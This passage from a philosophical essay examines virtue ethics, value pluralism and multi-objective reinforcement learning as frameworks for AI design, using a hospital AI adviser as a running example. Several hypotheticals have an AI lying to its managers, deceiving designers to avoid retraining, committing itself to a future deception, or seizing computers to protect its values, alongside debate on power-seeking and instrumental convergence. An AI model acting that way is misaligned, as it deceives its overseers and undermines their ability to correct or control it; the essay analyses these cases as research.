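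The borders of the range are also a problem. In the table, a visit beats the letter at every weight only if its kindness score is above about 8.89, so the model has replaced a suspiciously exact weight with two equally exact borders. Broome's doubts about sharp borders apply to both.

### The money pump

Defenders of completeness argue that an agent with gaps in her preferences can end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose the nurse plans to sit with the patient for an hour and five minutes. Her manager suggests writing the letter instead, and she agrees because she has no preference between the two. The manager then suggests sitting with the patient for an hour. She has no preference here either, so she agrees. She has swapped the longer visit for the shorter one, which she likes less. If she had paid a small fee for each swap, she would also have lost money, which is why the argument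 is called a "money pump". A nurse who was indifferent between the longer visit and the letter would have preferred the letter to the shorter visit, so she would have refused the second swap.

The simplest reply is that having no preference permits her to swap but doesn't require it, so the argument shows only that she might lose out.

She can also protect herself with a rule, such as never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the longer visit, she would then refuse the shorter one. She would refuse it only because of what she had turned down. If her manager offers her the letter or the shorter visit tomorrow, with no earlier offer, she can choose either. Her preferences are therefore still incomplete, though a critic might say that the rule makes her act as if she preferred the letter to the shorter visit. An AI system could follow the rule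 only if its state recorded the options it had refused. With that record, incomplete preferences don't have to lead to exploitation.

### Wedgwood's weighted virtues

*Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, by Wedgwood, is the most developed attempt to measure the virtues. He applies virtue words to acts, whereas Hursthouse starts from the character of the person who acts. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, he treats "just" and "generous" as names for ways an act can be good. One act can be much less just than another but only slightly less just than a third, and comparing these differences makes a numerical scale possible. Each virtue has its own scale, so Wedgwood doesn't have to claim that justice and kindness are amounts of the same thing.

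An act's justice can depend on facts that the agent doesn't know. Let Vᵢ(A, w) be the degree to which act A shows virtue i if the world is as w describes. The act's expected degree of that virtue is

Eᵢ(A) = Σ p(w | A) × Vᵢ(A, w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, except that the agent does it separately for each virtue and the scores belong to acts, not outcomes. Her overall score for the act is a weighted sum:

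α₁E₁(A) + α₂E₂(A) + …

(Wedgwood measures how far each act falls short of the best available and looks for the lowest total, which gives the same order.) He counts prudence, or proper care for one's own good, as a virtue but not a moral one.

People may reasonably weigh the virtues differently. A saintly person may put less weight on prudence than most people do. But nobody may ignore justice or prudence altogether, or give one virtue infinitely more weight than the others. An act is morally wrong if it is morally worse than every act that is best on some reasonable weighting.

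Suppose a nurse's shift has ended and a frightened patient has no visitors. The nurse can stay all night (A), stay for an hour and ask a colleague to look in later (B), or leave at once without telling anyone (C). The table gives each act a moral score and a non-moral score, which here measures prudence. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.8 on the moral score is reasonable.

| Act | Moral | Non-moral | Total at moral weight 0.4 | Total at moral weight 0.8 |
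|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay all night | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| B: stay for an hour | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| C: leave at once | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

If the moral weight is m, A totals 10m, B totals 8 − 2m and C totals 9 − 7m. Within the reasonable range of m, B is best below two thirds and A is best above it. C is wrong because it is never best in that range and is morally worse than both A and B. Staying for an hour (B) isn't wrong, even for a nurse whose own weights favour staying all night (A), which fits the common view that some good acts go beyond duty.

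The test also separates wrong acts from foolish ones. Suppose the nurse could stay most of the night but would then be too tired to drive home, for scores of 7 and 0. This option is never the best, but it is morally better than B, so it is foolish rather than wrong.

Whether C, leaving at once, is wrong depends on the other options. If B is unavailable, C beats A whenever m is below about 0.53, so C is no longer wrong. It seems reasonable that a nurse who would otherwise have to stay all night may go home. However, this change in verdict violates Brown's dominance condition, because C is wrong in one choice that includes A and permissible in another. Therefore, no single ranking of the acts can reproduce Wedgwood's verdicts, even though he uses a weighted sum at every step.

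The verdict also depends on the lower limit of the range. If a moral weight of 0.1 were reasonable, C would score highest at that weight, with 8.3 against 7.8 for B, so leaving at once would be permissible. Wedgwood gives no numbers for the limits. For Aristotle, deciding which weights are reasonable would be a large part of practical wisdom.

### Killing in self-defence

Wedgwood designed the theory for decisions under uncertainty. In a case from Seth Lazar, Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack, in which case killing him wouldn't violate his rights. A rule of minimising expected wrongness would require her to let herself be killed, because that is certain not to be wrong, but few people would accept this requirement.

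In Wedgwood's calculation, higher scores are worse. Alice's killing Bill scores 10 for injustice if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty, and her letting herself die scores 10 for imprudence. If there is a one in ten chance that Bill is innocent, killing him has an expected score of 1, against 10 for dying, so Alice may defend herself. A saint who puts more weight on justice might have more reason to die, but even for her, killing Bill wouldn't be wrong, because another reasonable weighting favours it.

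These numbers give the wrong answer when Bill is innocent. Killing him then scores 10, the same as dying. Wedgwood takes the numbers to represent the reasonable weighting most favourable to prudence, and on his test an act that ties for best on any reasonable weighting isn't wrong. So Alice could permissibly kill a man she knew to be innocent, though Wedgwood says that killing an innocent Bill would be objectively wrong. Raising the injustice score to 50 would fix this, and would permit the killing only if the chance of Bill's innocence was at most one in five. But choosing 50 over 10 requires a judgement, which the scale can't supply, about how much risk to an innocent person is acceptable.

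### The eloquent judge

*Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics"* (Egan, 2023) questions whether weights can represent how all the virtues are related. There may be pairs of virtues that nobody should trade against each other at any exchange rate. Egan's example is a judge who is more eloquent when announcing guilty verdicts. If eloquence has any weight at all, it will tip the balance towards a conviction in some close case.

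Egan describes justice as having strict priority over eloquence, but that still gives eloquence too much influence. If the evidence were exactly balanced, a judge who put justice first and used eloquence to break ties would convict someone for the sake of a better speech. More plausibly, eloquence gives her no reason to convict, though it matters when she chooses her words. Wedgwood allows for this in a footnote on a very similar case, where he suggests that the wit of a judge's opinion may not be a reason for ruling either way. He thinks considerations are sometimes cancelled in this way, but that when beneficence conflicts with justice, justice usually outweighs it without cancelling it. The footnote answers Egan's example, but only by adding something like Dietrich and List's relevance function to remove some considerations before the rest are summed.

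Egan also asks whether the framework is specific to virtue, since it seems to work whenever several kinds of value conflict and their relative weights aren't simply another fact about the world. Wedgwood's own list of virtues gives some reason for doubt, because it is W. D. Ross's list of duties, such as fidelity, gratitude and reparation, reinterpreted as virtues. Wedgwood could reply that the theory is a virtue ethics because it explains whether an act is permissible by the act's virtues. But he leans towards counting only whether an act is just, not whether it comes from a just disposition. On that version, the hospital clerk who reads the gentle truth from a script gets the same score as the one who says it out of honesty and concern. The theory is a good way to represent a virtuous person's choices, but it captures little about her reasons for them.

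Egan also raises a question about p(w | A), the probability of a world given the act. Suppose a nurse has found that she usually praises colleagues only when they deserve it. Her decision to praise someone is then evidence that they deserve it, which raises the expected honesty of the praise. She could make praise look honest just by deciding to give it. Decision theorists have long argued over whether such evidence should count, and Egan suspects that the dispute also applies to Wedgwood's theory.

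### Machines that recognise hard choices

If some choices have no best option, a machine that always names one misrepresents those choices. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes three changes to the design of AI systems.

- Designers should give systems judgements of value to work with, in place of stand-ins. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of a recruitment system that treats similarity to the CVs of successful employees as a measure of who would be a good hire.
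- They should build small models for particular kinds of decision, because a factory and a university look for different things in the people they hire.
- They should add "hard choice" to the answers a system can give, alongside choosing one option, choosing the other and tossing a coin.

Suppose the system finds two leading candidates for a job, one more productive and the other more creative in a team. It reports a hard choice and passes both files to the hiring committee. The committee may *commit* to productivity, which for Chang means putting itself behind that value and so creating a reason that didn't exist before. The system then makes the smallest change to its weights that puts the productive candidate ahead, and uses the new weights for later applicants. Or the committee may *drift*, picking a candidate without committing to anything. The system then records the choice but still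 treats the pair as a hard case.

On this view, the reason exists only if people actually make the commitment, so a machine's prediction of what the committee would commit to isn't enough. In Cherwell, Chang compares deferring to AI in hard choices with letting well-meaning parents make all one's decisions. The decisions might not be bad, but the life would be less one's own. This is a better argument for involving people than the claim that machines choose badly, since neither option in a hard choice is a mistake.

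Much of the design is still missing. The logician Kit Fine is working on mathematics to represent approximate differences in value, whereas a utility function represents the values themselves. The draft leaves open whether the weights should be ranges or ratios, and says that building the system would be very difficult. It doesn't explain how a system would distinguish a hard choice from a lack of information. It is also unclear which change counts as the "smallest", because raising the weight on productivity and lowering the weight on creativity could each put the same candidate ahead but affect later applicants differently. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the project as a one-year initiative that uses simplified "toy" models.

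Wang's model of many weightings would make part of this precise, but it could also lead the system to report fewer hard choices over time. If a committee commits to productivity, the system could drop every weighting that favours the other candidate. Each commitment would then shrink the set of weightings, and the system might eventually report no hard choices. A committee that wanted to reconsider its values would need some way to restore the dropped weightings.

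Wang also criticises Chang's earlier chapter for not specifying which kind of AI it is about. A language model can already describe a choice as hard and explain why when asked. He doubts that this counts as recognising a hard choice, since the model may only be predicting what people would say. Even so, the claim that current designs have no room for hard choices needs qualifying. His practical objection is more serious. Chang accepts that asking people will make AI too slow for some uses, and thinks that areas full of hard choices are poorly suited to AI anyway. But a self-driving car constantly has to divide small risks between its passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Many of those choices may be hard, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

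## What is the difference between promoting honesty and being honest?

Suppose a hospital's managers are deciding whether the AI adviser may tell relatives about mistakes in treatment. If they refuse, the adviser will have to give evasive answers for years. It predicts that they will agree if it tells them, falsely, that hospitals which admit mistakes never get sued. That lie would make thousands of its later answers more honest.

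Even with a score for how honest each act is, such as Wedgwood's, what the adviser should do depends on its aim. It should lie if it wants the highest total of honesty, but not if it wants to be honest in what it is saying now. Most people would call the adviser honest only if it refuses to lie, though explaining why is surprisingly hard.

### Promoting and honouring

In *Consequentialism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (1991) distinguished promoting a value from honouring it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2009) recounts his example of someone who thinks the study of history is the ultimate good. She honours that value by becoming a historian, and promotes it by doing whatever leads to the most historical study. Usually she can do both, but if she has a talent for making money, she might promote history more by becoming a banker and paying ten other people to study it.

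In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), Pettit applies the distinction to pacifists. Someone who honours non-violence refuses to fight even if refusing leads to more violence overall, whereas someone who promotes it might fight a war to end all wars. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell differed in this way, and although both opposed the First World War, they disagreed about the Second.

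Pettit distinguishes two versions of honouring in a footnote. The version he discusses requires a person to show a pattern, such as honesty, over her life as a whole. An adviser that honoured honesty in this way could still lie to the managers, because its own later honest answers would more than make up for the lie. A stricter version rules out the lie because it requires a person to show the pattern at each moment, even if her life as a whole then contains less of it.

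Promoting honesty can also go wrong when nobody tells a lie. A contributor to *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent that observes an event and writes an entry in a log. An honest agent makes the entry match the event, but an agent that only minimises the difference between them could change the event instead. Suppose the adviser has told a family that their mother will come home on Friday. If it promotes the accuracy of its own statements, it has a reason to get her discharged on Friday whether or not she is well.

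Honouring a value can look paradoxical, though. If lies are bad, it seems odd to refuse to tell one lie that would prevent a thousand others. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality*, discusses Philippa Foot's suggestion that consequentialism appeals to people because it always seems wrong to prefer a worse outcome to a better one. A rule that forbids a harmful act even when that act would prevent several similar harms seems to require people to prefer the worse outcome.

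Pettit turns the puzzle into an argument about consistency. If the adviser judges that honesty is right in its situation, it must judge the same for anyone else in that situation. Judging an act right gives one a reason to want people to do it, so the adviser has a reason to want everyone to be honest. Sometimes it can best satisfy this wish by lying. If it refuses to lie, it seems to treat its own honesty as more important than anyone else's, which the original judgement does not support.

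Pettit thinks people who honour values can avoid this problem only by treating "right" like "prudent". You can agree that it is prudent for a stranger to save money without having any reason to want him to. Similarly, if honesty is right *for the adviser*, this gives the adviser a reason to be honest but gives nobody else a reason to want it to be. Pettit considers this a substantial drawback, though not enough to rule the view out. Like Brown's similar conclusion, it matters less to someone designing a single adviser.

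### Stocker's hospital visit

Acting to promote a value can undermine the motive that would have made the act valuable. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, examines an example by the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which a man called Smith visits a friend in hospital. The friend is grateful until Smith explains that he came because his moral theory favoured the visit. A real friend would have come for the patient's sake. Friendship is valuable under Smith's theory, but he isn't acting as a friend when the theory is his reason for visiting.

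Smith could ignore the theory and visit out of affection, but then his motive would be unrelated to what he believes makes the visit right. Stocker called this split between motives and justifications "moral schizophrenia" and thought all modern ethical theories produced it. An adviser that told the grieving daughter the truth to increase the total amount of honesty in the hospital would be like Smith when he acts on the theory. It would give her the right answer, but it would treat her as one of many opportunities to increase that total.

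Consequentialists reply that what makes an act right need not be how people decide what to do. *Deontology* reports the philosopher Peter Railton's distinction between objective and subjective consequentialism. Under the objective version, the right act is the one that produces the most value. Under the subjective version, people should try to work out which act that is whenever they have to choose, and then do it. Someone can accept the objective version and reject the subjective one. If people who visit their friends out of affection do more good than people who calculate, the objective version supports acting from affection. Pettit likewise argues that a habit of asking what virtue requires may promote value better than a habit of calculating.

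Railton keeps a role for the theory by adding a counterfactual condition. Roughly, a good person acts from love or friendship but would act differently if she couldn't justify living that way. The condition limits what she does without being her motive.

This works well as long as she rarely has to check whether the condition holds. Woodcock calls the improved visitor Smithers. If Smithers compared visiting his friend once with spending an afternoon helping at a children's hospital, helping the children would almost certainly be better by his theory. If he made this comparison every week, he would never see his friend, and over the years he would lose the friendship, which is highly valuable by the same theory. Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan call such benefits "calculatively vulnerable", because people lose them by monitoring them. Pettit suggests leaving the calculation dormant until something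 unusual, such as an emergency, triggers it. Woodcock thinks living like this is possible and isn't a disorder, but he warns that it is harder than defenders of modern theories tend to admit.

Virtue ethics also needs to separate the standard of right action from the agent's motive, as Woodcock notes, crediting the philosopher Thomas Hurka. If Smith had said he came because a virtuous agent would characteristically visit, his friend would be no happier. Hursthouse's definition of right action therefore also works better as a standard than as a motive. Pettit (2023) argues in *A Morality Fit for Humans* that only utilitarian and similar forms of consequentialism conflict with ordinary moral psychology.

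With machines, one party can hold the standard while another makes the decisions. A designer might build an honest adviser because honest advisers do the most good, while the adviser tells the truth without considering that reason. But calculation may undermine this arrangement too. If the adviser learns why its designer made it honest, it may conclude that honesty matters only when it does good, and start looking for exceptions. The arrangement would be more stable if the adviser's reason for being honest now were also its reason for wanting honesty later.

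### Practices that sustain themselves

Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient tries to show how AI objectives could represent moral character and practical judgement. It argues that rational people mostly take part in practices, a term adapted from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, rather than aim at final goals. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which actions that meet the standards well tend to cause more such actions.

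The main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics not only meets separate criteria such as elegance, clarity or strong theorems, but also belongs to a larger story and leads to further good mathematics of many kinds. He observes that work which is good in one of these ways tends to produce work that is good in the others, and he tentatively conjectures that one quality underlies them all.

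Grietzer thinks that splitting Tao's account into a list of valuable results and a theory about what causes them misreads how people reflect on what they value. If understanding quantum physics turns out to be very useful, a typical consequentialist suspects that it was only ever valuable as a means. Most physicists don't conclude this when they mention its uses in technology. On Grietzer's reading, they cite those uses as evidence that quantum physics is part of something larger that is flourishing, modern science.

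Grietzer's formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and an honest person promotes honesty honestly. This advice would be useless if good mathematics had no effect on later mathematics, so Grietzer adds a "material efficacy condition". Of the mathematical work someone could do, the best work must also be roughly the most effective at producing more good mathematics. The condition holds only in ordinary circumstances. It fails, for example, if a billionaire promises to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research once the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand.

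The condition compares mathematical acts only with each other, so it needs a way to tell which acts count as mathematics. An AI mathematician that seized the Earth's computers to prove more theorems would presumably not be doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether a human mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. Practices also depend on outside help from people who build the offices or counsel the couples, and there must be limits on what these helpers may do. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that strips the Earth for computing power to serve one couple better.

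Virtues are supposed to provide these limits. Grietzer treats honesty, kindness and respect as "adverbial" practices because they are ways of doing anything and have no subject matter of their own. Applied to honesty, the efficacy condition says that a very honest person almost always has some very honest option that also makes later honesty more likely. This seems plausible where people remember who told them the truth, since trust makes honesty easier the next time, but less plausible in a corrupt office where the first person to report a fraud loses her job. Grietzer supports the condition mainly with examples, so how often it holds for honesty is an open empirical question.

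Grietzer has a further argument about cases where being honest and promoting honesty require different actions. People who can promote science only by publishing research submit their ideas to others, who may find mistakes. People who promote what they take to be the truth with bribes, threats and fraud bypass this check, so they spread their errors too. Similarly, if the adviser deceived the managers to make the hospital more honest, the hospital's future would depend on the adviser's own idea of honesty, and nobody would have had a fair chance to object to it. This answers Pettit's puzzle better than the claim that each agent's own honesty has special importance, but not completely, because a lie could still be a safe way to promote honesty in some unusual case.

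### Scoring the present act and the future ones

Grietzer offers a "first pass" at a decision rule. Applied to honesty, it gives each act a this score:

U(a) = f(honesty of a) + g(expected total honesty of the agent's later acts, given a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose, using invented scores, that f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. The adviser has three ways to address the managers. It can present all the evidence about admitting mistakes, including the doubts. It can leave out some minor doubts and teach the managers how to judge the evidence for themselves. Or it can make the false claim about lawsuits.

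| What the adviser says | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A simpler, instructive account | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| The false claim | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The adviser gives the instructive account. It accepts slightly less candour now because the managers will probably let it speak more freely later. It doesn't make the false claim, although that would do the most for its later honesty. Since g can vary by at most 3 points, the adviser never chooses an act that is more than 3 points less honest than another available act, however many future answers the choice could affect. If g had no limit, the adviser would make the false claim as soon as the claim's effect on later honesty was worth more than 9.5 points. A very large weight on honesty failed earlier because small gains in kindness could add up over thousands of readers, and a cap prevents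 this.

The rule is a utility function, so it doesn't show that an honest agent maximises nothing. But it is much more informative than the functions produced by consequentialising a theory, which may only list the theory's verdicts. The rule also isn't consequentialist in Grietzer's narrower sense, because the total depends heavily on whether the adviser itself performs the dishonest act. As written, the rule gives no weight to other people's honesty, which makes the adviser look rather preoccupied with its own record. Grietzer suggests in a note that a richer version could add a third term for everyone else's later acts.

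Because f applies only to the present act, the adviser's preferences can change as time passes. Let g be a tenth of the total honesty of the adviser's later acts, up to a limit of 3. On Monday, the adviser considers what to say at a meeting on Friday. A candid answer would score 9 for honesty, and the adviser's later acts would total 10. A misleading answer would score 4, and the later acts would total 20. On Monday, both answers are in the future, so the adviser compares total honesty of 19 with 24 and plans to mislead. On Friday, the candid answer is worth 9 + 1 = 10 and the misleading one 4 + 2 = 6, so the adviser tells the truth.

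This reversal is welcome and familiar, since many people have planned to tell a lie and then found that they couldn't. But on Monday the adviser can foresee that it will change course on Friday, which gives it a reason to commit itself in advance, perhaps by scheduling a misleading message to go out automatically. Whether the rule prevents this depends on how dishonest scheduling the message is.

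The size of the cap also matters. An adviser that will give thousands more answers might reach the limit of 3 whatever it says today. The later honesty column would then have the same value for every option, and the adviser would prefer laying out all the evidence to the instructive account, by 12 to 11. A designer would have to adjust g to how long the system will run. Otherwise the rule would require the adviser to be as candid as possible at every moment.

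Most importantly, the rule needs an honesty rating as an input. A score of 8 is fair if the simpler account is good teaching, but if the missing doubts would have changed the managers' minds, the account is spin and might deserve a 3. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so assigning the rating requires practical wisdom.

### Training for "promote x x-ingly"

Grietzer suggests getting the rating from a reward model, a system that scores another system's acts during training, most likely built on a language model. Training would reward honest acts but bound the total, so that piling up ever more honesty brings less and less extra reward. An appendix gives four conditions that honesty, or any other quality, would have to meet:

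1. The rating must pick out a natural enough quality that rewarding honest acts in some situations makes honest acts more likely in new ones.
2. When honest action takes resources, and an agent could get more of them by seeking power first, honest action must usually build up useful resources of its own. An aspiring actor could become president of the United States and then attract great directors. She could also start in a regional theatre and gain skill and reputation by acting well. These help her act but are less useful for anything else.
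3. Whatever ability the training has to reward, the system must always have a way to improve at it without becoming less honest. Grietzer's example concerns niceness. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep getting more effective while staying nice.
4. The trained system must help to produce a new reward model that human experts consider closer to what they mean by honesty, and it must be possible to repeat this step.

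Grietzer doesn't claim that any particular virtue meets these requirements. The third is hard to meet. In some kinds of negotiation, for example, a system that never bluffs may reach a point where it can't do any better, and pressure to improve would then favour bluffing. The fourth depends on the experts catching subtle evasions that the first reward model missed. If they miss them too, each new round may entrench the mistake.

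A reader commenting on Grietzer's essay on Substack objects that it never asks what excellence would be for a machine. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which is empty. If its nature is something else, we have no reason yet to expect it to match human virtues. Grietzer criticises people who override science with their own theory of what would be best for it, and the reader argues that imposing human virtues on machines from outside is similar. The objection weakens the claim that virtues come naturally to AI systems more than the claim that designers should aim for them. The reader also concludes that human virtues are the best prosthetic available.

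### Would a virtue-driven agent seek power?

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, especially power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs* asks whether this applies to agents that try to have certain traits. If designers want an AI that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something slightly different, it may still take over the world, because that is the best way to maximise its goal. But if they want a loyal friend and get a slightly distorted one, it is much less obvious that taking over the world is the best way to be that kind of friend.

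Such an agent could still plan. A good friend sometimes organises a birthday party, which means choosing actions for their results, but the planning serves the friendship and should stop when the party is over.

One contributor doubts that this describes an agent, and argues that a virtue is a policy that some motive has produced, so it can't be the motive itself. Virtue also lacks the general method that consequentialism has for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the results of each option and choose the best. A programmer could write down what a loyal friend does in each situation, and the program wouldn't seek power, but it would work only in the situations the programmer had thought of. Another contributor replies that Aristotle's virtuous person has practical wisdom, which includes predicting consequences. The sceptic answers that an agent that can predict consequences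 still needs a rule for choosing between options.

Grietzer's rule largely meets this demand. Given a rating of acts and a forecast of later acts, it determines a choice even in situations nobody has listed. But the agent now maximises something, which brings back the worry about power. Several contributors argue that power gives an agent more opportunities to act virtuously, so an AI that valued equality might gain control of everyone in order to enforce it. The person who posed the question thinks the answer depends on whether the agent works hard now to be able to show the virtue later, or shows it now and accepts that it may be less able to later.

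Suppose the adviser's designers plan to retrain it in a way that will make all its later answers evasive. Under the rule, cooperating openly scores 9 for honesty now and 0 for honesty later, while deceiving the designers to avoid the retraining scores 1 and 3. The adviser cooperates because the total is 9 rather than 4. Grietzer contrasts this with an AI that wants to maximise its transparency over its lifetime. That AI has a reason to seize power violently, because humans might otherwise make it less transparent.

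But a rule for honesty alone excludes only dishonest ways of gaining power. The adviser could announce that it is taking over the hospital's computers so that nobody can make it less honest. The announcement is candid, so it might score 9 now and 3 for later, for a total of 12, which is higher than any in the table. A rule that excludes this must also require the adviser to act respectfully, accountably and peacefully, as Grietzer intends. The designer then has several ratings to combine, and Grietzer defers the question of how the virtues fit together.

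Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how hard its task is. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion accepts that an agent with easy, limited tasks has no reason to take over the world. But people will want powerful AI systems to do very hard tasks, such as stopping other AI systems from taking over, and gaining a lot of power may be the easiest way to do them. In a later version of the discussion, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents*, another contributor concludes that virtue-driven agents are probably safer and may seek power less, but that any agent as capable as a human will pursue useful subgoals to some extent.

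Others argue the opposite. One imagines a superintelligent child who wants as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and cares about nothing after that. The child won't try to conquer the world, because there isn't time. Grietzer's adviser is a little like this child, since most of its score comes from what it is doing now. Some philosophers also question parts of the instrumental convergence thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent could let people change its goals without being irrational. The adviser's limited motive to avoid retraining doesn't depend on such a requirement, because the rule makes it value its own later honesty.

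Virtues can probably weaken a system's incentive to seek power and limit the means it uses to seek it, as long as the system has several virtues and the ratings are sound. They don't remove the incentive.

### Ngo's case for aligning AI to virtues

In *Aligning to Virtues*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compares virtues with three other possible aims for AI designers. AI systems that pursue good outcomes have an incentive to gain power, which puts them in conflict with people who don't share their values or don't trust them. Systems that follow fixed principles are safer but too rigid, since an act that is harmless for one AI may be very harmful if a million copies do it. Systems that obey their users will help some users harm others. Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty than politicians of any of these three kinds, and thinks the same may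 be true of AI.

Ngo gives several reasons to favor virtues. They cover more than rules do. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person makes sure that they understand her correctly. Virtues also let a system use what it knows about its situation, such as who is giving an instruction and how many copies of it are receiving that instruction. Honest systems can trust each other. And people who disagree about which politicians do the most good often agree about which ones are honest.

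Commenters on the post question most of these points. People may agree on the word "duty" but not on what a dutiful system owes, or to whom. A system can also describe a situation so that almost any act looks virtuous, for example by deciding that an opponent has broken his word and that attacking him is therefore just. One critic argues that if designers could reliably instil virtues, they could probably instil the right values directly, so virtues would be a less useful target. A defender answers that people seem to know roughly how to raise a virtuous child but not how to raise a good consequentialist. Another commenter points out that even a virtue ethicist needn't want a virtuous AI. She should build whatever a virtuous person would build, which might be a system that simply makes people's lives go well.

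The main drawback Ngo concedes is that virtues leave a system more freedom in how it decides, so it is harder to tell whether training has worked. If the rule is "never deceive a relative", a tester can look for deceptions. If the adviser is supposed to be honest *and* kind, and it gives the daughter a vague answer, the tester has to judge whether it was being tactful or evasive. Ngo expects this difficulty to grow for advanced AI whatever designers aim for, and thinks they may as well plan for it.

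This drawback is more serious when combined with another advantage Ngo claims. A person strongly committed to honesty is hard to talk into a white lie, and Ngo hopes that a virtuous AI would similarly keep its values when people try to train it to do harm. Companies might then be able to release models that outsiders can retrain but can't easily misuse. However, a system with a slightly distorted form of honesty might resist its designers' attempts to correct it just as firmly. Making a system's virtues permanent is therefore riskier when it is harder to check whether they are the right ones.

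## What do multi-objective methods add?

Grietzer's adviser needs ratings for respect and accountability as well as honesty, and its designer has to combine them. A weighted sum fixes how much a gain in one rating offsets a loss in another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the ratings separate during training, which lets a designer compare policies by other rules, or leave the comparison to someone else.

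### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is a vector with one number for each objective, rather than the single number used in ordinary reinforcement learning. For the adviser, a reward of (8, 7) means 8 for honesty and 7 for kindness. The agent adds up each entry separately over time, so the value of a policy is also a vector.

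Vectors often have no obvious order. If the first number measures honesty and the second kindness, (8, 7) is better than (6, 7), but (9, 3) is better than (8, 7) for honesty and worse for kindness. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no available policy dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of these policies' value vectors.

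The front discards policies that nobody with these objectives should want, but many policies can remain. For honesty and kindness respectively, the three answers to the grieving daughter scored (9, 3) for the blunt truth, (8, 7) for the gentle truth and (1, 8) for the comforting lie. All three are on the front, including the lie, because no other answer scores as high for kindness. If Hursthouse is right and the lie deserves less than 7 for kindness, the gentle truth dominates it and the lie is discarded. Inaccurate scores can therefore put the wrong policies on the front.

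### The case against a single reward

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. They accept that utility functions can represent these frameworks. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they propose that designers give each aspect of alignment its own entry in a vector reward.

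Silver and his co-authors pointed out that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weights restrict which policies an agent can find, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict priority order. Silver's group also treats multi-objective learning as a special case of reward maximisation. Vamplew's group says that single-objective learning is the special case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry.

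Separate rewards also help an agent adapt when the weights on them change. An agent that observes each reward can learn several policies at once and switch between them immediately, whereas it would learn little about how to behave under new weights from the total alone.

Another argument comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it has produced animals that pursue food, water, company and relief from pain for their own sake. One region of the brain may value these goals on something like a common scale, but Vamplew and colleagues note that their relative values change with context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence that animals don't use fixed weights, but they could still have a utility function that takes hunger into account when it scores a meal.

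The safety argument starts from an example in Silver's paper. An agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver's group offers this as a way for general intelligence to emerge, but Vamplew's group considers the agent very similar to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They also describe software agents that trade electricity for households, where bluffing could earn the most reward but still be unacceptable. A separate entry for honest dealing would at least record the bluff, but preventing it would depend on how the agent uses that entry.

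### A policy that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a patient's last hours were so bad that no true account of them could be gentle, and the adviser can follow one of three policies when talking to families in such cases. Under Policy A, the adviser reads out the notes. Under Policy B, the adviser gives a vague account that softens some facts and leaves out others. Under Policy C, the adviser says whatever will comfort the family.

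| Policy | Honesty | Kindness | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read out the notes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: give a vague account | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: say what comforts | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If kindness has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, A totals 10(1 − w), B totals 4 and C totals 10w. Whatever w is, either A or C totals at least 5, so no weighted sum selects B. A range of weights, such as Wedgwood's, wouldn't help, since B loses at every weight. Yet B is on the Pareto front, because neither A nor C dominates it. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the front that weighted sums can't reach.

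Maximin, a rule that picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, selects B. That isn't obviously right here, because a vague account is a little dishonest and a little unkind, and Aristotle warned against treating the mean as a midpoint. In other cases the balanced option is clearly better. If A gave a nurse's whole hour to one frightened patient, C gave it to another, and B divided it between them, many people would choose B even though dividing the hour wastes some of it. A weighted sum is a problem because it excludes B before anyone has considered which kind of case this is.

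### Average results and single runs

The adviser could also toss a coin for each family and follow A on heads and C on tails. Its average scores would be (5, 5), both higher than B's. But every family would get an answer with either no kindness or no honesty.

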